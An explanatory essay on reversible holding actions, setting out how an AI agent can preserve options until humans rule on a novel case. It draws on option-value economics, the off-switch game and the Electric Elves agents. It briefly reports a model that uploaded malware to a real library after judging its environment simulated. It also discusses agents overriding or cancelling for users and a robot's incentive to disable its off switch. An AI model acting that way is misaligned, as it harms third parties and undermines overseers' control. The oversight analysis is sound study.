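# Reversible holding actions: how an AI can buy time for a human ruling on a new case

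## What is a reversible holding action, and what problem does it address?

A reversible holding action is a provisional step that an AI system takes to keep options open until a human decides. The idea matters mostly for AI agents, which answer questions but also use tools to carry out tasks such as moving files, sending messages and changing settings. It addresses situations where an agent's instructions don't cover the case, something will happen soon whatever the agent does, and nobody with the authority to decide is available in time.

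Suppose an AI agent runs a library's digital archive, which contains the private letters of a donor who has since died. His heirs ask the library to destroy the letters, and a scholar asks it to publish them. The deed of gift, the document by which the donor gave the library his papers, covers neither request. A scheduled clean-up routine will delete the letters at midnight, and as far as the agent can tell there is no other copy. The trustees, who have the authority to decide, cannot meet for a week.

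The agent has four options. It can publish the letters, in which case the trustees could later take down the page but not recall the copies readers had made. It can destroy the letters. It can halt, stopping work and letting events continue without it. Or it can hold, which means it suspends the routine, as its ordinary permissions allow, seals the letters so that nobody can read them, and asks the trustees to decide.

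If the AI halts, the routine still runs at midnight and the heirs get the destruction they wanted, although no human ever decided on it. Halting is therefore less modest than it looks. The trustees owe everyone a ruling, meaning a decision on a question of value by a human with the authority to make it. Of the four courses, only holding lets them make that ruling with their options still open.

### Stopping the agent does not stop the clock

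Common engineering advice tends to conflate halting with holding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent should escalate to a human when its chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or when the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. On long tasks, the agent can pause, notify the human by email or Slack, and resume on approval. In the archive, publishing and destroying the letters are both irreversible, so the agent escalates in either case. It sends the email and pauses, and at midnight the letters are gone. The rule covers only the agent's own proposed action, not what happens elsewhere while the human is away.

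*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known formal model, also leaves out the options that can be lost during a wait. It gives a robot three moves: act at once, announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch, or switch itself off. The model assumes that if the human gives permission, the action yields exactly what it would have yielded without the wait. That assumption fails for the archive, because if the agent only asks and waits, publication will no longer be possible when the trustees meet. The agent needs a further move that keeps all the options open during the wait.

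*Claude's Constitution*, a statement by Anthropic of how its Claude models should behave, describes being paused as a "null action" that is rarely going to be harmful. That seems fair for a chatbot, but less so for an agent that controls moving equipment. If a crane stops with its load in the air, somebody still has to get the load down. Anthropic's terms for business customers now reflect this problem. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a French press report on the usage policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026, companies that let Claude control equipment capable of injuring someone must ensure that the equipment goes into a safe state if the AI disconnects.

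### Why the agent should not simply apply its objective

The archive agent presumably has an objective, something like "preserve the collection and widen access to it". Applied directly, that objective favours publication. But any such objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the library wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model that a human cannot write down her own utility function correctly.

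Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to Strathern and traces the idea to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear example from training a legal-reasoning model. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero. That proxy was designed to reward surface features of the text, so we can infer little about other systems from the size of the gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a proof that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits goes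 into specifying the proxy. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxy will still improve on the present level of performance.

Goodhart's law is relevant to one box of letters, even though nobody is optimising very hard over it, because a proxy can fail on inputs unlike the data behind it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score does go with genuine quality early in training. The link breaks in regions unlike that data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the related point that finite data specify learned objectives on only a subset of the possible inputs. Outside that subset, the formula still returns an answer, but nobody has compared it with what people want.

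A novel case is one that neither the system's instructions nor earlier rulings settle, so that comparison is most likely to be missing there. "Preserve and widen access" may have worked for ten thousand maps and parish registers because nobody objected to their publication and nobody had to weigh it against a dead man's privacy.

Longer instructions would help up to a point, but people and systems can apply specific rules poorly in situations the rules' writers did not anticipate, as Anthropic conceded when it announced its constitution in January 2026. If somebody added a clause about private letters, the archive might receive a donor's voice recordings a month later, and the clause would not cover them.

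The agent's guess may be good, and the trustees might well publish. But no one has checked the guess, and even an excellent prediction of the trustees' decision doesn't carry their authority. The argument for holding is that the agent can get a check without giving up much. If no check were available, or if getting one meant giving up a lot, the argument would be much weaker.

### Seconds against days

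The agent can read the deed, both requests and the catalogue in seconds, but the trustees need a week to meet and may want a lawyer there. Anthropic says Claude's position differs from a human employee's partly because Claude cannot always verify claims, take time to reflect or consult colleagues before it acts, and because its errors can repeat across many conversations. If this agent ran the same clean-up routine in a hundred archives, it could make the same mistake in each one before anyone came in to work.

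Slow correction would matter less if the agent only produced text. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, notes that people can later correct a wrong figure, whereas an executed action has already happened. The library can't undo a deletion on Monday the way it could retract a mistaken catalogue entry.

A holding action deals with the mismatch by splitting the job between the agent and the trustees. The agent suspends the routine before midnight, which takes a second, and this gives the trustees the days they need to weigh privacy against scholarship.

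### Four conditions for a good holding action

The seal on the letters is a good holding action because it leaves every serious option open, someone other than the agent can undo it, its drawbacks are tolerable for the expected wait, and a ruling is actually coming.

The trustees of the archive have more than two serious options. They might publish the letters with names removed, close them for fifty years, or give them to the heirs. Sealing the file keeps all of these possible. Handing the letters to the heirs "for safekeeping" or releasing a redacted edition to the scholar would rule out some of them, though both look like sensible compromises. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and a compromise can lose it just as an extreme choice can. Still, no step keeps every option open. If the scholar's book goes to press on Thursday, sealing the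 letters for a week rules out publishing them in time for the book. The agent has to judge which options are serious, so choosing a hold still involves a little of the value question.

Requiring that someone else can undo the step protects against the agent itself. If the agent encrypts the letters and keeps the only key, the trustees' freedom to decide depends on the agent still running and cooperating next week. An ordinary archivist should be able to lift the seal and restart the routine without the agent's help. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents should check with their users, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The user has 30 days to restore a thumbnail that the agent moves to the Trash, but cannot recover one that it deletes permanently. Reversibility comes in degrees, and a 30-day window is long enough for trustees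 who meet in a week but may be too short for a board that meets every quarter.

The harm a hold does depends on how long it lasts. Sealing the letters for a week barely burdens the library, takes some of the scholar's time, and exposes the heirs to a week of worry and a small risk of a leak. The heirs could object that the hold is hardly neutral, since they wanted the letters gone and the agent stopped a routine that was about to delete them. They are right that the hold changes what happens at midnight. But the trustees can still order the destruction after a hold, whereas a deletion would leave them nothing to give the scholar. If the heirs reply that the mere existence of the letters injures them, the agent should count that injury as a harm that grows until the trustees decide. It is probably bearable over a week but might not be over three years.

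Finally, a ruling must be on its way. The agent must send the trustees the question, both requests and an account of what it has suspended, and somebody must put the matter on the agenda. An agent that seals the letters and tells no one has decided the case, because the letters stay closed to everyone indefinitely, which neither the heirs nor the scholar asked for.

### Recognising a novel case

Before it suspends anything, the agent should find out whether it faces a question of value or only lacks a fact. Pochampally treats these as separate reasons to ask. "Which of the two files do you mean?" requests a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" requests permission, which an agent can lack even when it knows every fact. In the archive case, the agent may not know whether the donor left a note with his solicitor, whether the heirs own the copyright, or who scheduled the clean-up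 routine and why. If the trustees approved the routine two years ago specifically to clear out private correspondence, an earlier ruling already covers the letters and the case is not new. An agent that suspends the routine would then be overriding the people it claims to be waiting for.

Even when the facts are known, there may still be a question of whether a dead man's privacy outweighs the interest of his letters, which can't be settled by searching the catalogue.

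Value premises are easy to miss because they are embedded in reasons that sound factual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people hand over their judgement to language models in real use, gives the example of an assistant that tells someone to take a job because it pays more. The higher pay is a fact, but the advice also assumes that pay should come first. The study's coding guidelines count that value judgement as the assistant's own unless the user has explicitly put pay first. "Publish, because the letters are historically important" has the same structure. The scholar can document the letters' importance, but nobody with authority has said that importance should take priority.

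An agent can get this classification wrong in either direction. The closest measurements come from Pochampally, who gave ten models 156 short scenarios and compared their choices with the majority view of three human annotators. The models went ahead in 20 to 59% of the cases where the annotators would have held back or checked, and held back in 19 to 29% of the cases where the annotators would have gone ahead. To some extent, models that made fewer errors of one kind made more of the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of acting wrongly and the highest rate of holding back needlessly, but GPT-OSS-20B did badly on both.

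An "error" in these figures is a departure from a reference that was itself contested, because the annotators, who were computer-science students, agreed unanimously on only 79 of the 149 scenarios that had a majority label. The scenarios also concern permission for everyday actions, which is related to novelty but not the same. Another result bears directly on novel cases. The models had trouble when nobody had spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, but when Pochampally gave three of them an explicit written policy, they followed it with 97.3 to 100% balanced accuracy.

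An agent may have a written rule and still fail to see that it applies. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The malware was removed within an hour, but the upload arguably broke an explicit prohibition in Anthropic's constitution. An archive agent could similarly conclude that the letters were test data, and would then see no case to refer to anyone.

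The opposite mistake, seeing novelty everywhere, is less dramatic but also harmful. An agent that makes it will suspend the library's routines every night and send the trustees so many referrals that they stop reading them, leaving every held case without a ruling. It also gains an unintended power to set aside standing instructions by calling a case novel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar tension in their model, where an agent that is overconfident in its evaluations is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In the archive, a needless hold takes some trustees ten minutes and delays an applicant by a week, while a missed hold means losing the letters. An agent in real doubt should therefore hold, provided this doesn't happen every night.

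## When is it worth keeping a choice open?

Holding has drawbacks even when it goes well. To judge whether they are worth accepting, the agent needs some idea of how much better a later decision would be.

Economists worked out the basic answer in 1974 by studying land development. A paved forest stays paved, and nobody knows when paving it what the forest would have been worth in twenty years. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, set out the problem for environmental policy, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers show that a planner who replaces every unknown with its average, and then picks the option with the best total, commits to irreversible projects too often. This is a mistake even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk, because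 the averages leave out the chance to decide differently once more is known, which only the reversible option offers. Economists call the resulting pull towards the reversible option the irreversibility effect.

### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a compact version of the problem. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now or later, and development can't be reversed. The planner knows the benefit of development in the first period but not in the second, because the later benefit depends on an unknown, θ, such as whether a wild plant on the tract turns out to be useful. Benefits rise linearly with the amount of land developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of it or none. The planner learns θ by the second period whether or not the land has been developed, because the knowledge comes from research rather than development.

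If the planner develops now, there is no second decision and the research comes too late to matter. If the planner preserves the land, its value depends on whether the planner expects to learn anything. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, 0 for preserved land, 1 for developed land, and E for an average over the possible values of θ. Then preserving the land now is worth:

- without learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
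- with learning: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

In the first line, the planner picks the option that is better on average. In the second, the planner learns θ and then picks the option that is better for that value. The average of the best outcomes can't be lower than the best average outcome, so the second line is at least as large as the first. The difference is the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to learn before the second decision, given that the first decision left the choice open.

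That last condition makes quasi-option value distinct from the ordinary value of information, as Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*. If the case for developing at once is overwhelming, a free forecast is worth nothing to a planner who will develop anyway. It would still be worth something to a planner who had preserved the land, even if preserving it was a mistake.

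Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild relative of corn found in the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant is perennial, and breeders hoped to pass that trait to farmed corn. They estimated the habitat's value as of before the plant was discovered. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion for developing the tract and $0.763 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, so a planner should have developed at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. Fisher and Hanemann describe the example as partly hypothetical, and several of the probabilities are assumptions, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of the habitat's actual value. But the example shows that waiting can be worth a good deal even when development has a much higher expected benefit.

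### The archive in numbers

The same calculation works for the letters. Suppose publication is worth 10 if the trustees would approve of it after hearing both sides and taking advice, and -20 if they would not. Not publishing is worth 0. The agent puts the chance of approval at 0.8. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out redaction, long closure and the trustees' other options.

| Course | Trustees would approve (0.8) | Trustees would not (0.2) | Expected value |
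|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | -20 | 4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold, then follow a perfect ruling | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Hold, then follow a ruling that is wrong one time in five | 8 | -4 | 5.6 |

Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 20 = 4. Holding for a perfect ruling gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the library still gets the 10 when publication is right and avoids the loss of 20 when it is wrong. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, and the agent should accept at most that much wait cost, the loss that builds up while the decision is unmade. If sealing the letters for a week causes the scholar, the heirs and the trustees a total loss of 3, the agent should hold, but if the loss is 5, it should publish, at least by this arithmetic.

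Unlike the forest, which stays standing if the planner does nothing, the letters survive only if the agent acts.

The value of the hold depends heavily on how close the agent is to being indifferent between publishing and not publishing. If p is the probability that the trustees would approve, publishing now is worth 30p - 20 and holding for a perfect ruling is worth 10p. When p is above two thirds, the hold therefore adds 20(1 - p), which is 4 at p = 0.8, 1 at p = 0.95, and 0.2 at p = 0.99. The gain peaks at about 6.7 when p = 2/3, where publishing now is worth the same as not publishing. Below that, the agent wouldn't publish without a ruling, so the hold adds 10p because the trustees might approve.

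So an agent that wrongly believes p is 0.99 will see almost no point in asking. If p is actually 0.8 and waiting reduces the payoff by 1, the agent will publish and give up a net gain of 3, and its own calculation will show no sign of the error.

### A positive option value is not an order to wait

Waiting can have some value and still not be the best choice, which people who argue for keeping options open often overlook. In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman disputed whether quasi-option value was always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They describe quasi-option value as a correction, like a tax that a planner who ignores future learning should add to the price of developing now. Sometimes the project is still worth doing after the tax. They quote Arrow and Fisher as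 saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

If p = 0.95 in the archive case, the quasi-option value is 1, because a ruling would still catch the one case in twenty where publication is a mistake. But if waiting loses 2, the agent should publish, because that loss exceeds the value of keeping the choice open.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an exact rule, which is to add the quasi-option value to the "simple option value" and act now only if the project's net present value is higher than that total. The simple option value is Traeger's term for the value of being able to do the project later, even if the agent learns nothing in the meantime. In the archive, with a free hold, all three values are 4, so the agent should hold because 4 is less than 4 + 4. The rule also avoids a second common error,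 found in the simplest cost-benefit test, of comparing doing the project now only with never doing it. In the archive, that test compares 4 with 0 and favors publishing now, because it ignores the possibility of publishing next week.

He also distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 work on business investment, which counts only the gain a decision-maker would actually get by postponing. In the example with p = 0.95 and a wait cost of 2, the quasi-option value is 1 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. A reader who sees "the option value is positive" therefore needs to know which value the writer means before concluding anything about waiting.

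### When the ruling may be wrong

Trustees make mistakes. They might skim the papers, or have only one side in the room. Let e be the probability that their ruling differs from what they would have decided with full information and enough time, and suppose for simplicity that e is the same in both directions. When publication is right, which happens with probability 0.8, the library now gets its 10 only if the trustees don't err. When publication is wrong, they let it through with probability e. So holding is worth:

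0.8 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 - 12e

At e = 0.2, holding is worth 5.6 before subtracting any loss from waiting, and the largest acceptable loss from waiting falls from 4 to 1.6. At e = 1/3, holding is worth 4, the same as publishing now. When e is above 1/3, holding is worse than publishing on the agent's own guess, even if waiting loses nothing.

The loss arises because a hold commits the agent to obeying the trustees. Free information shouldn't make anyone worse off if they may ignore it, but the agent may not ignore the trustees' ruling. Suppose e is exactly one third and the trustees refuse publication. Given how often they err and how likely approval was to begin with, the agent would still calculate a two-in-three chance that publication was right, and at those odds publication is worth exactly 0. If the trustees were any less reliable, the agent would calculate that publishing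 was better than obeying their refusal, but it would still have to obey.

The agent also has to supply the value of e itself. If it persuades itself to think poorly of the trustees, it has an argument for not consulting them, even though they are the people who would normally correct that opinion.

### The off-switch game as the same inequality

The off-switch game, which gives a robot the choice between acting, asking and switching itself off, rests on the same comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write U for the value to the human of the robot's proposed action and π(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to ask is then:

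Δ = E[π(U) × U] - max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the robot's expected payoff if it asks and obeys. The second is its expected payoff from acting on its own guess or doing nothing, whichever is higher. With the archive's payoffs and a perfectly reliable human, Δ is 8 - 4 = 4, the same as the quasi-option value. With trustees who err at rate e, Δ is 4 - 12e.

Their first theorem is that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she permits an action exactly when it benefits her. In that case, Δ equals either the expected good the robot would miss by always switching off or the expected harm it would do by always acting, whichever is smaller. For the letters, those amounts are 8 and 4. If the robot believes that both good and bad outcomes are possible, Δ is positive and the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

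The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. The paper contrasts a human who presses the switch with a bolt of lightning that knocks the robot out. Lightning is equally likely to strike whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. Trustees who decided by tossing a coin would give the AI no information either. In that case e = 0.5, and holding is worth 2, half as much as publishing now.

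The second half of the paper models human error more realistically, by making the human more likely to err when little is at stake. The chance of permission is 1/(1 + exp(-U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10 in the archive, the trustees wrongly block a good publication 27% of the time but wrongly allow a bad one only 12% of the time, because twice as much is at stake with the bad one. Holding is then worth about 5.4. The agent should therefore worry about the error rate on serious mistakes, since a single overall figure for the trustees' reliability can mislead it.

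For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the second theorem reduces the whole question to two terms:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's permission responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment. The second is the loss from asking, which grows with how strongly the robot's estimate favours one course and how often the human chooses the other. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

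The toddler example shows that "always defer to the nearest human" is a bad rule, but the same mathematics could lead a robot to discount every human's judgment as it does the toddler's. If the robot is completely certain of U, asking is optimal only if the human never errs, and real humans do err. So the robot is willing to be corrected only while it has doubts about U. A system that learns from each ruling will tend to grow more certain, and if its starting assumptions were wrong, it may become certain of something false. This is the dangerous case for anyone relying on the result, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such misspecified models to later work.

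Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't fix this, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. In the paper's simulations, the game yields the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches the true uncertainty, and value falls faster with extra uncertainty when the robot has more actions to choose from. In the paper's model, the human's decision is also the only source of information about U. If another source were available, a robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it can, and then deciding for itself. An archive agent with access to the donor's email is in roughly that position.

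So the inequality explains why deferring is often sensible, but it is a poor basis for the duty to defer. The trustees still have the right to rule on the letters when the agent's estimate of e passes one third. A library would be wiser to require holding in cases like this and use the inequality to choose which cases the requirement covers.

### When learning does not favour the reversible choice

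In the archive example, as in the land model, the prospect of learning always counts in favour of the reversible choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that in any all-or-nothing choice of this type, a decision-maker who would hold when expecting a little information would also hold when expecting more. Epstein thought this result trivial and was more interested in choices of degree, such as how much to spend or build, where the prospect of learning can count against keeping options open.

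One of Epstein's cases is a household dividing its wealth between spending now and saving. Saving seems to keep more choices open, since money already spent is gone. Epstein found that expecting to learn more about the future can lead the household to save either more or less, depending on which of two effects is stronger. The household will be able to use its savings better once it knows more, which is a reason to save more. But it will also need less of a cushion against a bad guess, which is a reason to save less.

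Greenhouse gases raise a similar difficulty. A government that expects to learn a lot by 2035 may reasonably emit more until then than one that has to fix its whole path today, because it can plan to cut hard if the news is bad. Nobody can easily take back this year's emissions, which suggests caution while the science improves, but this limits the first government only if the news is so bad that it would want to emit less than zero.

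Epstein's other example is a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn the price buys fewer machines and adjusts by hiring. If workers are of little use without machines, it may buy more, since extra machines let it expand if the price is high. Although the purchase is irreversible, it increases what the firm can do later.

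Researchers disagree about how common such exceptions are. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds much more widely than Epstein's results suggest. They show that some conditions later authors took to be necessary are only sufficient, so a model can fail them and still show the effect. They also redefine the effect as a move towards the most flexible position, which doesn't have to be the smallest investment, and on that definition the firm is no exception. They accept two real violations but think them special and probably unimportant in practice. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as flexible, and an agent faces that question too. If the archive agent spends money it can't get back on scanning the fragile letters before the trustees meet, it takes an irreversible step that leaves the trustees with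 more options.

A different exception arises when only the irreversible act produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann, in their 1985 reply to Freeman, give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They agree with Freeman that this strengthens the case for some development, and say that how much depends on how quickly development produces the information. They think the problem rarely arises in conservation, since botanists can study a plant without clearing its habitat. An archive would face this problem if the trustees said they couldn't judge the public's reaction until some letters were released. Releasing three harmless letters might then be better than sealing everything, if the reaction to those three helps predict the reaction to the rest.

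Sometimes waiting will bring no new information. In the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) observes that delay can beat acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the act will have become more valuable. If the trustees will meet next week with the same papers and no more time to read them than the agent has, a hold won't improve the decision, and if it has any drawbacks it will make matters worse.

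### If there is nothing to discover

So far the agent has treated the trustees' approval as a fact it doesn't know yet, and has put a probability on it. This is reasonable if the trustees have settled views. But they may come to the meeting with no view, read every letter, listen to the heirs and the scholar, and still find that the reasons don't settle the matter.

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls this a hard choice. The two options are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She says such options are "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career as a physician and one as an architect. Publishing the letters with names removed and closing them for fifty years might be on a par.

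The two-period model cannot represent parity, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The agent cannot fix this by giving both options a 5, because a small bonus, such as an offer from the scholar to pay for the cataloguing, would settle a choice between equal options but need not settle one between options on a par.

Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertain ones. When people are merely uncertain, she says, nothing about the options rules out tossing a coin, but in a hard choice the options themselves never make a coin toss permissible. In her wider account, a person settles a hard choice by committing to an option instead of discovering which was best. If that is right, the agent's 0.8 might be an excellent forecast of the vote, but it can't be the probability that one course is better, because there is no fact about which course is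 better. Quasi-option value is then zero, since it consists entirely of the gain from learning. This leaves open whether the agent has any reason to wait.

The obvious reason to wait is that the commitment is the trustees' to make, however well the agent can predict it. The model can't express this as it stands. In Traeger's version, welfare depends on what happens in each period and on the state of the world, not on who made the choice. It seems better to treat authority as a limit on what the agent may do before a ruling, and to let the agent make its calculations within that limit. One could instead add a bonus for any outcome the trustees chose, and tell the agent to hold whenever the bonus exceeds the wait cost. But the theory provides no way to set the size of the bonus, and a sufficiently eager scholar could push the wait cost above it, so that the agent would act without a ruling.

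Legitimacy is partly different, since it concerns whether the losing side has reason to accept the outcome. The heirs may hate the result, but after a hearing they know who decided and why, and they have someone to complain to. A hearing also tends to bring out facts, which the model already includes as information, so adding a separate allowance for legitimacy risks counting the same benefit twice.

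Consistency fits the model best. Suppose two more collections of private letters arrive this year, with the same stakes and the same right answer. A perfect ruling on the first box then gains 4 on each of the three, so a hold is worth it even if it loses up to 12, compared with 4 for the first box alone. A bad ruling would also apply to all three. In Chang's view, consistency has to come from the trustees, because if they commit the library to protecting its donors' privacy, they give it a reason to treat the next donor the same way. The agent's guess about the first box doesn't give the library that reason.

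Chang doesn't conclude that machines should never choose for people. She expects systems that do so to become more common whatever anyone decides, and proposes that designers build them to recognise hard choices and bring in a human at that point. The human still has to commit to an option. If the trustees, tired after a long meeting, toss a coin over the letters, the library will have waited a week for something the agent could have done before midnight.

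## How should an agent choose between deciding, asking and buying time?

So far the archive agent has only compared acting on its own guess with holding until the trustees rule, but trustees don't always reply. If the agent suspends the clean-up routine for a week and hears nothing, it must extend the suspension, let the routine run, or decide for itself. It would do better to consider these options on the first night.

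*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) shows how an agent can plan for the possibility that a person won't reply. An agent with "adjustable autonomy" varies how much it decides for itself depending on the situation. In most earlier work, the agent chose once, either acting alone or handing the decision to a person and waiting. Scerri and colleagues replace that single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance, such as "ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide". They also treat buying time as a separate action, whose benefits and drawbacks the agent can weigh against those of deciding and asking.

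### Electric Elves

The idea came out of the failures of Electric Elves, a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) look back in *Electric Elves* on seven months in which almost a dozen of these agents ran continually. The project began as a study of how software agents coordinate, and the paper's opening lists adjustable autonomy among the problems that nobody had anticipated.

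Friday's most frequent and hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday could. But questions interrupted her work, and she might not see them if she was away from her desk.

The first version of Friday learned from each user with decision trees, a standard method that turns past examples into branching rules. It recorded about a dozen features of each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. One tree then determined the action, and a second determined whether to ask first. If Friday had to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting to hear from it.

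The team then added a time-out, so that Friday acted on its own after five minutes without a reply. This helped, but the system still made mistakes once it was running day and night. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it to choose. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time-out, and cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. Another Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but repeated delays like that could just as easily be a way of avoiding a decision.

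The time-out ensured a decision, but it left that decision to Friday regardless of how well Friday could make it. Scerri and colleagues argue that when a reply is late, the agent should consider a less disruptive step that gives the user longer to answer, such as postponing the meeting. It should also plan ahead, so that it postpones once by a sensible amount instead of fifty times by five minutes.

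### Putting a price on time

Their model has four parts:

- EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision that a given person or agent makes at time t. It averages over good and bad outcomes, so a small chance of a disastrous mistake can pull it down a long way.
- P(t) describes how likely the person is to reply at time t.
- W(t) is the total wait cost by time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, by which time all the damage has happened.
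- D is the delay action. It has a value, D_value, which is how far it sets back the clock, and a cost, D_cost, which the agent incurs at once.

Without a delay, a decision at time t is worth EQ(t) - W(t). If the agent takes the delay action at an earlier time Δ, the decision is worth:

EQ(t) - W(Δ) + W(Δ - D_value) - W(t - D_value) - D_cost

By time Δ the agent has already run up a loss of W(Δ), and the delay doesn't recover it. From then on, losses build up along an earlier and usually flatter part of the curve, from W(Δ - D_value) to W(t - D_value). If Friday postpones a three o'clock meeting by fifteen minutes at three o'clock, the next few minutes of indecision cost only what they would have cost at a quarter to three. (These signs follow the paper's table of equations. A formula in its running text reverses two of them.)

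To value a whole strategy, the agent works out what a reply would be worth at each moment, weights it by the chance of a reply at that moment, and adds up the results. For "ask, then decide alone at time T if nobody has replied", this gives:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (EQ_user(t) - W(t)) dt + Pr(no reply by T) × (EQ_agent(T) - W(T))

The archive case fits this form. W stays near zero all evening and jumps at midnight, when the routine deletes the letters. Suspending the routine is a delay action that moves the deadline from midnight to next week.

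### A worked example

Suppose a human replies in any given hour with probability 0.5. The human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2. Waiting loses nothing in the first hour and 6 in the second, but the agent can give up 1 to secure a delay that prevents the second hour's loss.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for one hour, then decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 | 6 |
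| Ask for two hours, then decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (10 - 6) + 0.25 × (2 - 6) | 5 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (10 - 1) + 0.25 × (2 - 1) | 7.5 |

Without the delay, the agent should give up after one hour. Waiting a second hour gives it a better chance of a good decision, but the penalty for waiting outweighs the gain. The delay makes the second hour worthwhile. The agent uses it only if the first hour passes without a reply, which happens half the time, so the average penalty for the delay is 0.5.

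If the second hour also passes without a reply, the agent can consider delaying for a third. Deciding now is worth 2, and asking for another hour is worth 6 before subtracting any loss from the delay, so delaying again is better only if that loss is less than 4.

If every delay carried the same penalty of 1, the fiftieth would look as worthwhile as the first. The agent would never decide, and by its own calculation it would be right, because unlimited delays at that penalty make the whole strategy worth 9. An agent that ignores the growing annoyance of everyone else involved will reason like the Friday that postponed fifty times. If the penalty instead doubles with each delay, from 1 to 2 to 4, the agent delays twice and is indifferent to a third delay.

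### When each step pays

Scerri and colleagues prove three general results about which steps belong in a strategy. One is that the agent should eventually take the decision back from a person who hasn't replied if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own.

Suppose each hour of waiting causes the same loss and the person is equally likely to reply in any hour. An agent with good reason to wait at ten o'clock then has the same reason at midnight, so it should leave the decision with the person indefinitely, even though the total loss may become large. A time-out makes sense when the hourly loss grows or a reply becomes less likely, but not merely because the agent has already waited a long time.

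Another result is that a delay is worthwhile if and only if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes itself. The benefit tends to be greatest when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. In the worked example, having the delay available raises the value of the best strategy by 1.5 when the human replies with probability 0.5 each hour. At 0.9 it adds only 0.5, since the human will probably reply in time without it. At 0.1 using the delay would leave the agent worse off, because the human probably won't reply in the extra hour either. An archive agent that suspends the routine for a board that never answers its email is in this last position, at least if it considers only expected value.

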